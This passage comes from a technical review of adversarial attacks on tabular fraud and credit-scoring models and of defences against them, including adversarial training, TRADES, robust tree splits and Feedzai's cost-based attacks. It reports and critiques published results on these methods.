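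The PR-AUC after filtering is especially misleading. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, no altered record passed the filter, yet the reported scores equal those for unaltered records. PR-AUC can't be computed on an empty set, so these scores apparently come from the original records. They measure ordinary detection, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of robustness.

#### Why masking raises one count and lowers another

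Masking can raise or lower the number of feasible flips, depending on which columns the model relies on. It raises the number by removing changes that would make a record invalid, but lowers it by removing changes that would have fooled the model.

On Lending Club, the reported rates imply about 2,829 flips before masking, 73% of them valid. After masking there were 2,832, all valid. So the network was about as easy to fool when the attack could change only fields a borrower can influence, such as income, purpose and loan amount. The mask mainly stopped the attack from breaking rules that the instalment projection did not repair, probably including the limit on open accounts.

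On IEEE-CIS, the mask reduced total flips from about 198 to 4.3. Most of the changes that had fooled the network were in columns the mask froze, such as the payment platform's internal values. Part of this reduction may come from the test's assumptions, since some of the frozen columns might really change with the payment.

On Sparkov, impossible category values caused much of the drop in PR-AUC. The dataset's 11 raw fields become 75 columns, most of them one-hot columns for state, merchant category and gender. Each can move by only 0.1, but the small effects add up. Once projection cancelled those moves, PR-AUC recovered from 0.005 to 0.440. Projection also ruled out any real change of category, such as using a stolen card at a different kind of shop, so the 17 and 13 feasible flips may understate what a fraudster could do.

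The counts also include changes that would not help a fraudster. Zeng and colleagues count flips in both directions, so a good loan that the network wrongly flags after the attack counts as much as a default that it misses. The Lending Club test set has about 26,800 loans, including roughly 5,400 defaults, but the 2,832 flips don't show what share of those defaults the attack got past the network.

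### Which model looks most robust?

Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, to compare the network with XGBoost and with the combined model described earlier. The table shows PR-AUC, with the best model under each protocol in bold.

| Dataset | Unconstrained: network | XGBoost | Combined | Filtered: network | XGBoost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
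| European cards | 0.651 | **0.774** | 0.728 | 0.651 | **0.774** | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the models' ranking reverses completely. XGBoost drops almost to the random baseline of 0.035 under the unconstrained attack but comes first after filtering. On Lending Club, the combined model replaces XGBoost in first place, and on Sparkov only the bottom two models swap places.

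Zeng and colleagues conclude that the protocol can change which model a team would select, but the reversal does not show which model is safer. On the three datasets with rules, the network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered records, so the filtered ranking probably reflects ordinary detection for the other models too. Many of the records behind the unconstrained ranking are impossible. They did not run Square Attack with projection or masking, so it is unclear which of the three models would best resist a fraudster limited to valid changes.

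The damage also depends on the attack. On the European card data, Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, while HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.002. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest record that changes the decision, with no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the two attacks may have altered records by very different amounts. Because HopSkipJump requires so much computation, Zeng and colleagues ran it only on XGBoost, with one seed on Lending Club and two on IEEE-CIS.

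All these figures are averages over at most three seeds, using 10% subsamples of the datasets. The combined model's 0.007 lead over XGBoost on Lending Club is therefore a weak reason to prefer it.

The budget also doesn't account for what each change would cost the fraudster. An ε of 0.1 lets every numerical column move by a tenth of a standard deviation. In the worked example, cutting the payment from 539 to 246 would cost the fraudster more than half the proceeds, while waiting a few hours might cost nothing. A fraudster could also change a field that is free to alter by far more than ε allows. Zeng and colleagues call the budget a stress test and leave monetary costs to future work. The same limit applies to their finding that adversarial training was the best neural-network defence on the three datasets with rules.

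## How does adversarial training work on transaction data?

In adversarial training, developers look for the model parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each record as harmfully as the rules allow. Mądry and colleagues write this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted changes δ, for example up to ε in either direction for every feature, and E is the average over records. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The label y stays fixed.

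Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so developers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is a single FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues combine the loss on the altered record with the loss on the original:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments. With α = 0, the model learns from altered records alone.

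Random changes are a poor substitute for the gradient step. After FGSM training, Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, down from 89.4%. Two networks trained instead on digits with random noise of up to ε per pixel still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of them. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce difficult records for the model to learn from.

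### The FGSM training loop

On transaction data, one round of training has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled records and standardise their features.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss with respect to its features, holding the model's parameters fixed.
3. Move each feature by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Repair the altered record by restoring frozen columns, enforcing valid ranges and categories, and recomputing dependent fields.
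5. Compute the loss on the altered records using their original labels. For the mixed version, average it with the loss on the unaltered records.
6. Update the parameters to lower this loss, then draw the next batch.

Suppose a batch contains the fraud from the three-feature example, with ε = 0.5 and a learning rate (the factor that scales each update) of 0.1. As before, the altered record has values of 1.3, 0.0 and 1.5 and a fraud probability of 0.58. Training on it raises the amount's weight from 0.90 to 0.95, the count's from 1.10 to 1.16 and the bias from −2.50 to −2.46. The hour's weight stays the same because the altered hour is exactly zero. The updated model gives the altered fraud a probability of 0.63. Legitimate payments in the same batch push the parameters the other way.

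The update treats the altered records as fixed data, although a real attacker would respond to the new parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at the altered record gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neither condition strictly holds for their networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

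The attack has to run again in every round because the model's parameters keep changing. Melo and colleagues point out that an adversarial example made before training is probably very different from one made afterwards. A developer who generates a file of altered frauds once and adds it to the training data therefore defends mainly against the old model's weaknesses.

### PGD training and TRADES

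PGD training replaces the single FGSM step with several PGD steps and repairs the record after each one. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps per image for handwritten digits and seven for colour photographs, and trained only on the altered images. They started each attack at a random point and ran it once per batch, because each image would get a new starting point the next time it came up. Zeng and colleagues trained their fraud and credit networks on CAPGD examples, with the same ε of 0.1 as in their tests.

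PGD's extra steps approximate the inner maximum more closely and reduce the risk of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks. However, a small network may be unable to fit the harder examples. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest digit networks learned the task under ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. In fraud detection, such a network would probably label every transaction legitimate, and its accuracy would still be high because fraud is rare.

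TRADES changes what the model learns from the altered record. In its objective, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, add a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered records:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{δ ∈ S} D(x + δ, x).

The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered records. D measures how far the prediction moves under attack, and β sets how much that matters. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the fraud probability is p on the original and q on the altered record,

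D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For the example payment, p = 0.82 and q = 0.58 give a D of about 0.16. The ordinary loss is 0.20, so the total loss is 0.35 with β = 1 and 1.14 with β = 6. Zhang and colleagues used these two values of β in their main experiments. On colour photographs, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased their network's accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

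D and its gradient are zero at the original record. An FGSM step from there would leave the record unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise before the first gradient step.

Zhang and colleagues note that the second term can also be computed on unlabelled data, because it doesn't use the label. A bank could use it on recent payments whose outcomes are not yet known. But the term penalises inconsistent predictions even when the original prediction is wrong. If the model misses a fraud, training with this term makes it more likely to miss the altered version as well.

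### What training does to a logistic regression

For logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let y be +1 for a fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment. The ordinary loss is

ln(1 + exp(−yz)), where z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b.

An attacker raises the loss by lowering yz. The gradient-sign perturbation lowers it by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|, the most that the cap allows, so the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| − yz)).

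Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, but their printed formula multiplies the whole exponent by y, which gives the penalty the wrong sign when y = −1.

The term ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| resembles an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of their absolute values to the loss. Here the term is inside the loss function, so its effect depends on the record. With ε = 0.5 and the example's weights, the term equals 1.2. For a fraud with a raw score of 6, it increases the loss by only 0.006, because the model still assigns a high fraud probability after the attack. For a missed fraud with a score of −3, it increases the loss by 1.17. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if a model already fits its data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

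#### A separate budget for each feature

If feature i can move by at most εᵢ, the same algebra gives

ln(1 + exp(Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ| − yz)).

A feature that the fraudster can't change gets an εᵢ of zero and drops out of the penalty. In the earlier example, the fraudster can change the amount and hour but not the 24-hour count. The table compares a uniform budget of 0.5 with separate budgets for each feature, where the count's budget is zero.

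| | Contribution to original score | Reduction, uniform budget | Reduction, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.62 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hour | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 24-hour count | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Bias | −2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.52 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Worst-case score | | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Worst-case loss | | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Under the uniform budget, the count accounts for nearly half of the reduction, even though this fraudster can't change it. Training on these attacks makes the model rely on the count less than it should.

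The effect is clearest when the attack alters both classes. Suppose a fraud has a standardised count of 2.0 and a legitimate payment has a count of 0. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the fraud's count to 1.5 and raises the legitimate payment's to 0.5, which halves the gap between them. The count now separates the classes less well, so the model gains less from giving it a large weight.

In a logistic regression that uses only the count, a large enough budget makes the model ignore it. When training alters both classes, the best weight is zero once 2ε reaches the difference between the average counts of frauds and legitimate payments, or once ε reaches it if training alters only frauds. If the difference is 0.8, a uniform ε of 0.5 applied to both classes would therefore bring the weight to zero. With εᵢ = 0 for the count, the model would use it as in ordinary training.

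### Which class to alter

Adversarial training with the general min-max objective alters every record. Melo and colleagues alter only the frauds, which fits the threat better because honest customers have no reason to make their payments look suspicious. Altering legitimate payments to look like fraud also trains the model to classify suspicious patterns as legitimate, so it may catch fewer real frauds.

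Altering only frauds can raise the scores of legitimate payments. In a logistic regression, the attack lowers every fraud's raw score by the same amount, and the model can compensate by raising its bias, which applies to every payment. In the example with a uniform ε of 0.5, raising the bias from −2.5 to −1.3 would return the attacked fraud to its original score of 1.52. It would also raise the fraud probability of an average legitimate payment, with all three features at zero, from 0.08 to 0.21.

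At a fixed threshold, such a model catches more attacked frauds but raises more false alarms. Its ranking of payments hasn't improved, and the operator could get the same result by lowering the threshold. A fair test therefore compares models at the same false-positive rate. Melo and colleagues do this by measuring partial AUC up to a rate of 1%.

### Class weights, oversampling and the share of altered records

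Many developers offset the rarity of fraud by giving each fraud more weight in the loss. To balance the European card data, each fraud would need a weight of about 578. For a given model, this weight does not affect the FGSM perturbation, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number leaves its signs unchanged. However, it makes each altered fraud count 578 times as much in the parameter update. With TRADES, developers must also decide whether to apply the weight to the second term. Without it, every record in that term has equal weight, and nearly all the records are legitimate payments.

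Class weights don't ensure that a batch contains any frauds. With a batch size of 128, which Baviskar used, about 80% of random batches from the European data would have none, so an attack that alters only frauds would have nothing to alter. Baviskar's software can balance the batches instead, but using balanced batches and a weight of 578 together would correct for the imbalance twice.

Synthetic oversampling adds artificial frauds, often by choosing a point between two real ones. Developers need to create these records before the attack step, since the perturbation depends on the current model. They also need to repair invalid values. For example, a point halfway between a Visa fraud and a Mastercard fraud has half of each card type. A synthetic fraud may already lie among legitimate payments, and the attack can push it further in. Its fraud label then becomes doubtful, and training on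 it could increase false alarms. This risk follows from how the two methods work, but its size would have to be measured.

Adversarial training also requires choosing what share of records to alter. Goodfellow and colleagues give altered records half the weight in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues train only on altered records. Melo and colleagues, who trained LightGBM, altered only 5% of the frauds. With larger shares, performance under attack improved faster in the early rounds but ended at a similar level, and performance on clean data was lower. Zeng and colleagues do not specify what share they altered or whether they altered both classes, which makes their training results harder to reproduce.

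### Categories and the cost of changing them

Freezing the categorical columns is the simplest way to keep altered records valid. Baviskar's software keeps numerical features within their valid ranges and locks the categories it treats as immutable. When ε is below 0.5, resetting a one-hot block after each step has the same effect as freezing it. In both cases, the model never trains on a record whose category has changed.

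Freezing categorical features can leave out the changes that matter most. In the IEEE-CIS experiment in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) assume that a fraudster can change only the card type, email domain and device type. All three are categorical, so freezing them would remove the entire attack.

Kireev and colleagues instead give every change a cost and limit the total to a budget. Raising a numerical feature can cost more or less than lowering it. Switching a category completely costs as much as the cheapest available switch, and switching it partway costs a proportionate share. If a complete switch costs 2, moving halfway between two card types costs 1. No real card is halfway between two types, but allowing such values lets the researchers use gradient steps during training. The permitted set still includes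 every real change within the budget.

Limiting the total cost of an attack produces a different attack from capping each feature separately. Suppose that moving the amount by one standard deviation costs 1, moving the hour by one standard deviation costs 0.2, and the count is fixed. With a total budget of 0.5, an attacker could move the amount by 0.5 standard deviations, which lowers the example's raw score by 0.45, or move the hour by 2.5 standard deviations, which lowers it by 1.0. For a linear model, the best attack puts the whole budget into the feature with the largest ratio of absolute weight to cost, whereas FGSM changes every feature.

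The limit can also vary with the value of the fraud. Kireev and colleagues set it to the fraudster's gain minus a minimum profit. If the minimum profit is zero, a fraud worth 2,000 has a limit ten times that of one worth 200, which concentrates the protection on the most valuable frauds. When they use this limit in training, they assume that altering the record doesn't change the gain. This is reasonable if the fraudster changes the email domain, but not if they reduce the payment amount.

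### The limits of the promise

The training objective covers only the changes in S. If the worst-case loss for a record is close to zero, no change in S can fool the model on that record. Mądry and colleagues call this a guarantee, but it holds only for the true maximum loss. A low loss against FGSM or PGD shows only that those searches found no change with a higher loss. The objective also averages over the training data, so a low average doesn't rule out successful attacks on some records or on new payments.

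For logistic regression, the exact formula gives the lowest score that any permitted change can produce, so there is no uncertainty about whether a search missed a worse one. With budgets of 0.5 for the amount and hour and zero for the count, the example fraud's score can't fall below 0.87, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, the model will flag this payment under every permitted change.

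That result no longer holds if the fraudster switches to another stolen card, a tactic Melo and colleagues include in their attacks by resetting the card's 24-hour count to 1. If a count of 1 corresponds to −0.5 in standardised units, the example's raw score falls to −1.23 and its fraud probability to 0.23, even if the amount and hour stay the same. Setting εᵢ to zero for the count was therefore correct only for a fraudster who keeps using the same card.

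An attack that slightly exceeds the numerical budget can also defeat the defense. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack went just past that value. The training objective gives no reason to expect protection beyond the budget, although some may occur.

### Computing cost

A gradient computation runs a record forward through the network and then works backwards to find how the loss changes. Ordinary training needs one per record for each pass through the data. FGSM training needs two, one to find the perturbation and another to update the parameters. The mixed loss can also be trained with two, because the computation on the original record can supply both the input gradient and part of the parameter update.

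PGD with k steps needs k + 1 gradient computations. TRADES needs k + 2, because its update uses both the original and altered records. The table gives the average number per training record. In the frauds-only columns, altered frauds replace the originals, except in TRADES.

| Method | All records altered | Frauds only, 0.17% of records | Frauds only, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
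| FGSM | 2 | 1.002 | 1.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 1.01 | 4.5 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 1.02 | 6 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41 | 1.07 | 21 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 12 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

The first column is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' observation that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. That observation comes from images, where researchers alter every record. When developers alter only frauds and leave the classes unbalanced, ten PGD steps add only about 2% to the number of gradient computations, so speed is a weak reason to prefer FGSM. The actual slowdown would be larger than 2%, because the steps must run one after another and hardware handles very small batches inefficiently. Balancing the batches also removes most of the reduction in computation that comes from altering only frauds.

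Searching directly for valid changes takes much more computation. Kireev and colleagues' search attack requires thousands of model evaluations and can take seconds per record. They use it to test finished models and use the faster gradient approximation for training.

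## How are tree-based fraud models hardened without gradients?

A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses one of its split thresholds. Suppose two trees score a payment on standardised features. One adds 1.2 to the raw score if the 24-hour count exceeds 1.5 and subtracts 0.8 otherwise. The other adds 0.9 if the amount exceeds 1.0 and subtracts 0.6 otherwise. A fraudulent payment with a count of 2.0 and an amount of 1.8 scores 2.1. A tiny change in either feature leaves the score at 2.1, so the gradient is zero for both features and FGSM returns the payment unchanged.

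A zero gradient doesn't make the model hard to fool. Lowering the count to 1.4 and the amount to 0.9 takes the score to −1.4. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) wrote the attack as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They relied on the fact that K thresholds divide a feature's values into K + 1 intervals, and moving a value within its interval never changes the score. A solver can find the smallest change that fools the ensemble, although this can be very slow for large models. On images of handwritten 2s and 6s, boosted trees and random forests were about as accurate as the best of the other models but were the easiest to fool.

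To harden a tree ensemble, developers can borrow from a neural network, change how the trees choose their splits, or search for attacks without gradients during training.

### Borrowing from a neural network

The simplest approach is to compute gradient-sign perturbations on a network trained for the same task, then add the altered frauds to the trees' training data. This helps only if attacks transfer between the two models, as they seemed to for the random forest in Fok and colleagues' card test. The network's gradients don't show where the trees' thresholds lie, so the trees may remain vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them.

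In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to represent each category, such as an email domain, by an embedding, a short list of learned numbers. They trained these embeddings to resist any change of category that a fraudster could afford, then merged those that were nearly the same and trained ordinary tree ensembles on the result.

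The merging is essential because a tree can put a threshold between two numbers however close they are. Once two email domains share an embedding, switching between them can't affect the score, but the trees also can't use any difference between those domains to detect fraud.

The table gives the accuracy of LightGBM with and without these embeddings. The researchers balanced the classes, so random guessing would score 50%.

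| Dataset and attacker's budget | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Robust embeddings: clean | Robust embeddings: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

On IEEE-CIS, the embeddings raised the score under attack by 24.6 points and lowered it on clean data by 1.9. On the simulated payments, the reduction on clean data (3.5 points) was larger than the gain under attack (2.6). The IEEE-CIS result also depends on the price list. Kireev and colleagues price a stolen card at $20 or more, so an attacker with $10 could change the email domain and device type but not the card type.

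### Scoring a split by its worst case

To choose a split, an ordinary tree tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, instead score each threshold as if an attacker had already moved the training records. Only records within ε of the threshold can cross it, but n such records can end up on the two sides in 2ⁿ ways. Checking them all at every possible split would take too long, so the researchers' method for boosted trees checks four cases:

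- no record crosses the threshold;
- all the nearby records end up on the right;
- all the nearby records end up on the left;
- the nearby records on each side swap places.

The lowest of the four scores becomes the threshold's score, and the tree picks the threshold with the highest one.

#### A worked split

Take four legitimate payments with standardised amounts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, and four frauds with amounts of 1.2, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.1. With regularisation turned off and a starting fraud probability of 0.5, XGBoost's formula for the quality of the first split reduces to

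gain = ½ (d_L² / n_L + d_R² / n_R),

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of payments on the left and right, and d_L and d_R are the differences between the numbers of frauds and legitimate payments on each side. The table compares two thresholds with ε = 0.3.

| | Threshold 1.1 | Threshold 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that can cross | 2 legitimate, 2 frauds | none |
| Gain if none cross | 4.00 | 1.33 |
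| Gain if all end up on the right | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Gain if all end up on the left | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Gain if the two sides swap | 0 | 1.33 |
| Lowest gain | 0 | 1.33 |

Ordinary training picks a threshold of 1.1, which separates the classes perfectly. But if the four payments nearest the threshold swap sides, each side has two frauds and two legitimate payments, and the split is useless. Robust training picks 1.65, the only threshold whose lowest gain is above 1.00. This split misses two of the four frauds even when nobody attacks.

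The four cases don't always include the worst one. At a threshold of 1.25, the lowest of the four gains is 1.00, but the gain falls to 0.27 if only the legitimate payment at 1.0 and the fraud at 1.3 cross the threshold.

#### Different limits for different features

A separate team, Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), addressed this weakness in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. Their method assigns the nearby records one at a time, each to whichever side makes the split worse. In the example, this finds the gain of 0.27. On average, the method solved the worst-case problem better than the four-case rule in 93% of comparisons.

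They also set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, based on how difficult or expensive each change would be for an attacker. Suppose fraudsters can lower their amounts by 0.3 but honest customers change nothing. In the worst case, the threshold of 1.1 now misses the frauds at 1.2 and 1.3, which gives a gain of 1.33. That equals the gain at 1.65, where the tree misses the same two frauds even without an attack. The less accurate split therefore no longer has the better worst-case score.

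The team's best model for detecting links posted by Twitter spammers was 10.6 times as costly to evade as a model with ordinary training. Allowing larger changes in training generally reduced accuracy and raised the false-positive rate, and it did not always make the model more robust.

#### Tests on fraud data

Hongge Chen and colleagues tested boosted trees on 11 datasets, none of which covered payment fraud. The average change needed to fool the model rose by a factor of 1.15 to 5.18. Accuracy stayed about the same on several datasets but fell from 96.5% to 88.0% on one.

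More recently, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several training methods on at most 10,000 IEEE-CIS payment records. They allowed every feature to change by about 0.00015 and used an exact solver to check whether any permitted change could fool each model, so the results don't depend on how well an attack searches.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
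|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| Forest with Hongge Chen's split rule | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Boosted trees with Hongge Chen's split rule | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Forest with Groot, a faster robust split rule | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Robust Boost, which changes the boosting loss | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |

The researchers also tried *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019), a method designed to minimise the loss under attack as each tree grows, but it didn't finish within the 48-hour limit.

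The gains look large, but Gerlach and colleagues warn that models can appear robust by mostly predicting the majority class. Robust Boost's identical scores would be consistent with this, and only its recall could rule out that explanation.

Attacks in this comparison also overturned 87% of the ordinary forest's correct labels, which is puzzling because the researchers chose the attack size to overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct labels. The improvement over ordinary training may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. Results for such small changes also provide little evidence of how well the training works against fraudsters who halve a payment or switch email domains.

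Robust splits did worse than robust embeddings in Kireev's test, where the attacker could change categories. On IEEE-CIS, a forest with Hongge Chen's split rule was 69.0% accurate with or without an attack, compared with 81.0% for a forest with the embeddings. The 2026 benchmark FraudBench adds no evidence here, because Zeng and colleagues applied adversarial training only to neural models.

### Searching for attacks during boosting

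Boosting adds trees one at a time, so developers can attack the unfinished ensemble and train the next tree on the results. Kantchelian and colleagues call this adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they used a fast greedy search to alter up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each training image, then added the altered copies to the training data. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its error rate on clean images fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%, although this required deeper trees.

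The model became much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool by every other measure of change the researchers tested, including small changes spread across the image. Hongge Chen and colleagues suggest that the first trees may be the weak point. Each new tree learns from the latest attacks, but the first trees, which learned from few or none, remain in the ensemble. Chen's group uses a method that makes every tree robust from the start.

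Developers can also run the search once and retrain on the altered records it produces. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested this on phishing data with Square Attack, the random search that Zeng and colleagues ran on XGBoost. After the researchers added altered records equal to 25% of the training set, XGBoost's robustness score under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, but the same attack had produced the added records.

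### Feedzai's study of card payments

Melo and colleagues applied search-based training to data from a payment-processing network. They kept every card with at least one fraud and 5% of the other cards, which gave about 180 million payments and made fraud more common than in the original data. They computed roughly 250 features that experts had designed for a production system. They then kept only the card-not-present payments, such as online purchases, which left about 34 million payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

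The first ten weeks of data were used for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. This split is closer to real use than a random one, because the model has to score payments made after those it learned from. Without adversarial training, the LightGBM model had a partial AUC of 0.42 up to a false-positive rate of 1%, and a recall of 0.58 at that rate.

#### From raw fields to engineered features

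The attack changes only raw fields, and the software then updates the engineered features. It first changes the categories and location, then the time, then the amount, and finally resets the card's history if the fraudster has moved to another card.

Some of these updates are exact. If a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including a current payment of 100, halving that payment reduces the total to 1,150. The software can then recompute any ratios that use the total. When the fraudster switches cards, the software copies all the details of another card in the data so that they match each other.

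Shifting a payment's time is harder because it changes which earlier payments fall within each feature's window. Recomputing every window for every attempted attack would be slow, so the researchers estimate the new values. For large groups, such as all payments to a big merchant, they look up the feature's average value at the new hour. For small groups, such as one card's payments, a regression model predicts the new value from the payment's original features and the length of the shift. They dropped the features these models predicted poorly, and doing so did not significantly reduce the original classifier's performance.

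#### The price of each change

After interviewing fraud experts, Melo and colleagues assigned a cost to each change and limited the total cost of an attack.

| Change | Permitted range | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | any available value | 3 |
| Location | places common in the data | 4 |
| Time | up to a week earlier or later | up to 18 |
| Amount | from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
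| Card reset (new card number, same other details) | – | 33 |
| Card switch (all card details new) | – | 49 |

Making every change at its maximum, including a card switch, requires a budget of 100. The card switch alone requires 49, so a budget of 30 rules it out and a budget of 65 leaves 16 for other changes.

The costs of changing the amount and time grow logarithmically. If cutting the amount to 2% costs the full 26, halving it costs about 4.6. Because the time formula counts milliseconds, even short delays have high costs. If a week's delay costs 18, a one-minute delay costs about 9.8, although waiting a minute is surely much less than half as inconvenient as waiting a week. The researchers describe their values as illustrative.

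#### The search and the training loop

The greedy search tries a range of values for every field it can change, keeps the single change that lowers the fraud score most within the budget, and repeats the process from the altered payment. It requires only the model's scores, not its internal structure. Random search succeeded on between about 20% and 80% of frauds, depending on the budget, and greedy search fooled the model more often at nearly every budget.

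The researchers first train a LightGBM model on clean data. They attack a small sample of the training frauds, replace the originals with the altered versions, and run more rounds of boosting. They then attack all the validation frauds to see whether the model has improved, and repeat the cycle until its performance levels off. Because the new trees are added to those trained on clean data, Hongge Chen's concern about weak early trees could apply here too.

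#### Results

Adversarial training avoided losses of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than random guessing, while the adversarially trained models kept much more of their performance.

On clean test payments, adversarial training reduced partial AUC by 4% to 7%, with the largest loss for models trained on the strongest attacks. If these are relative losses, partial AUC fell from 0.42 to about 0.39–0.40. In validation, the chosen settings had reduced it by only about 1%. The final models trained for longer and scored later payments, either of which could explain the larger loss.

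If adversarial training recovers the full 30% on altered frauds and loses 4% to 7% on unaltered ones, a rough estimate is that it would improve overall partial AUC once altered frauds make up more than about 12% to 19% of all frauds. The threshold would be higher if the recovery were only partial.

#### Why larger training changes did not always help

Training with a budget of 82 gave about the same robustness as training with 65. Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to both budgets allowing the same kinds of change. Both cover a card switch, and the extra 17 points only allow more changes on top of it.

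Training with a budget of 30 protected the model against small attacks better than training with larger budgets did. At 30, the training examples changed only the amount, location and network details, so the model could specialise in resisting those changes. It could also keep relying on the card's history, which an attacker with this budget couldn't reset. A larger budget lets the search reset that history, and training on the resulting examples probably makes the model rely on it less. This would weaken the model against fraudsters who keep using the same card.

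In the tests that included time changes, the researchers compared only two training budgets, 30 and 100. Training at 100 protected against a wider range of attacks.

#### What the tests leave open

Melo and colleagues describe their model as generalising to new attacks. The test attacks altered later payments and used different budgets from the one in training, but they had the same list of possible changes, the same costs and the same method of updating features. If the list omits a common tactic, the tests can't show whether the model resists it. Any systematic error in the estimated card histories would also affect both training and testing, and the model might have learned to recognise that error.

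Results from lending suggest that this overlap matters. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) trained and tested models on Lending Club data with several families of attack. Adversarial training helped substantially when the test attack came from the family used in training. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, a coarse corruption that uses no gradients, gave smaller gains that carried over less to other attacks.

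The Feedzai data are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or try other attacks on the same payments. Melo and colleagues suggest testing against an attacker with full access to the model. They also propose testing on data from a period when fraudsters are known to have changed tactics, using a model trained before the change.

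## How much robustness has been gained, and at what cost?

Adversarial training is the most common defence in research on tabular attacks. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* counts 18 studies that use it, but finds that researchers seldom test attacks against defended models. In most of these tests, the attack resembles the one used in training. This favours the defence, so the results are probably near the upper end of what a fraud team could expect.

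Measuring the gain takes four scores: the ordinary model's and the hardened model's, each on unaltered and on attacked records. A higher score under attack doesn't by itself mean that the model is harder to fool, because the hardened model may rank all records better. The rise has two parts:

rise in attacked score = change in clean score + reduction in the loss caused by the attack.

Only the second part is a gain in robustness, and studies often leave out one of the scores needed to calculate it.

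### Results on four datasets

Zeng and colleagues attacked their CAPGD-trained network with CAPGD again, at the same ε of 0.1. They used the projected-and-masked version on the three datasets with rules and an unconstrained version on the European card data. The table gives mean PR-AUC with standard deviations over three seeds, and rough 95% intervals for the change, calculated from these by Welch's method.

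| Dataset | Random ranking | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, attacked | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.316 ± 0.004 | +0.211 (0.20 to 0.22) |
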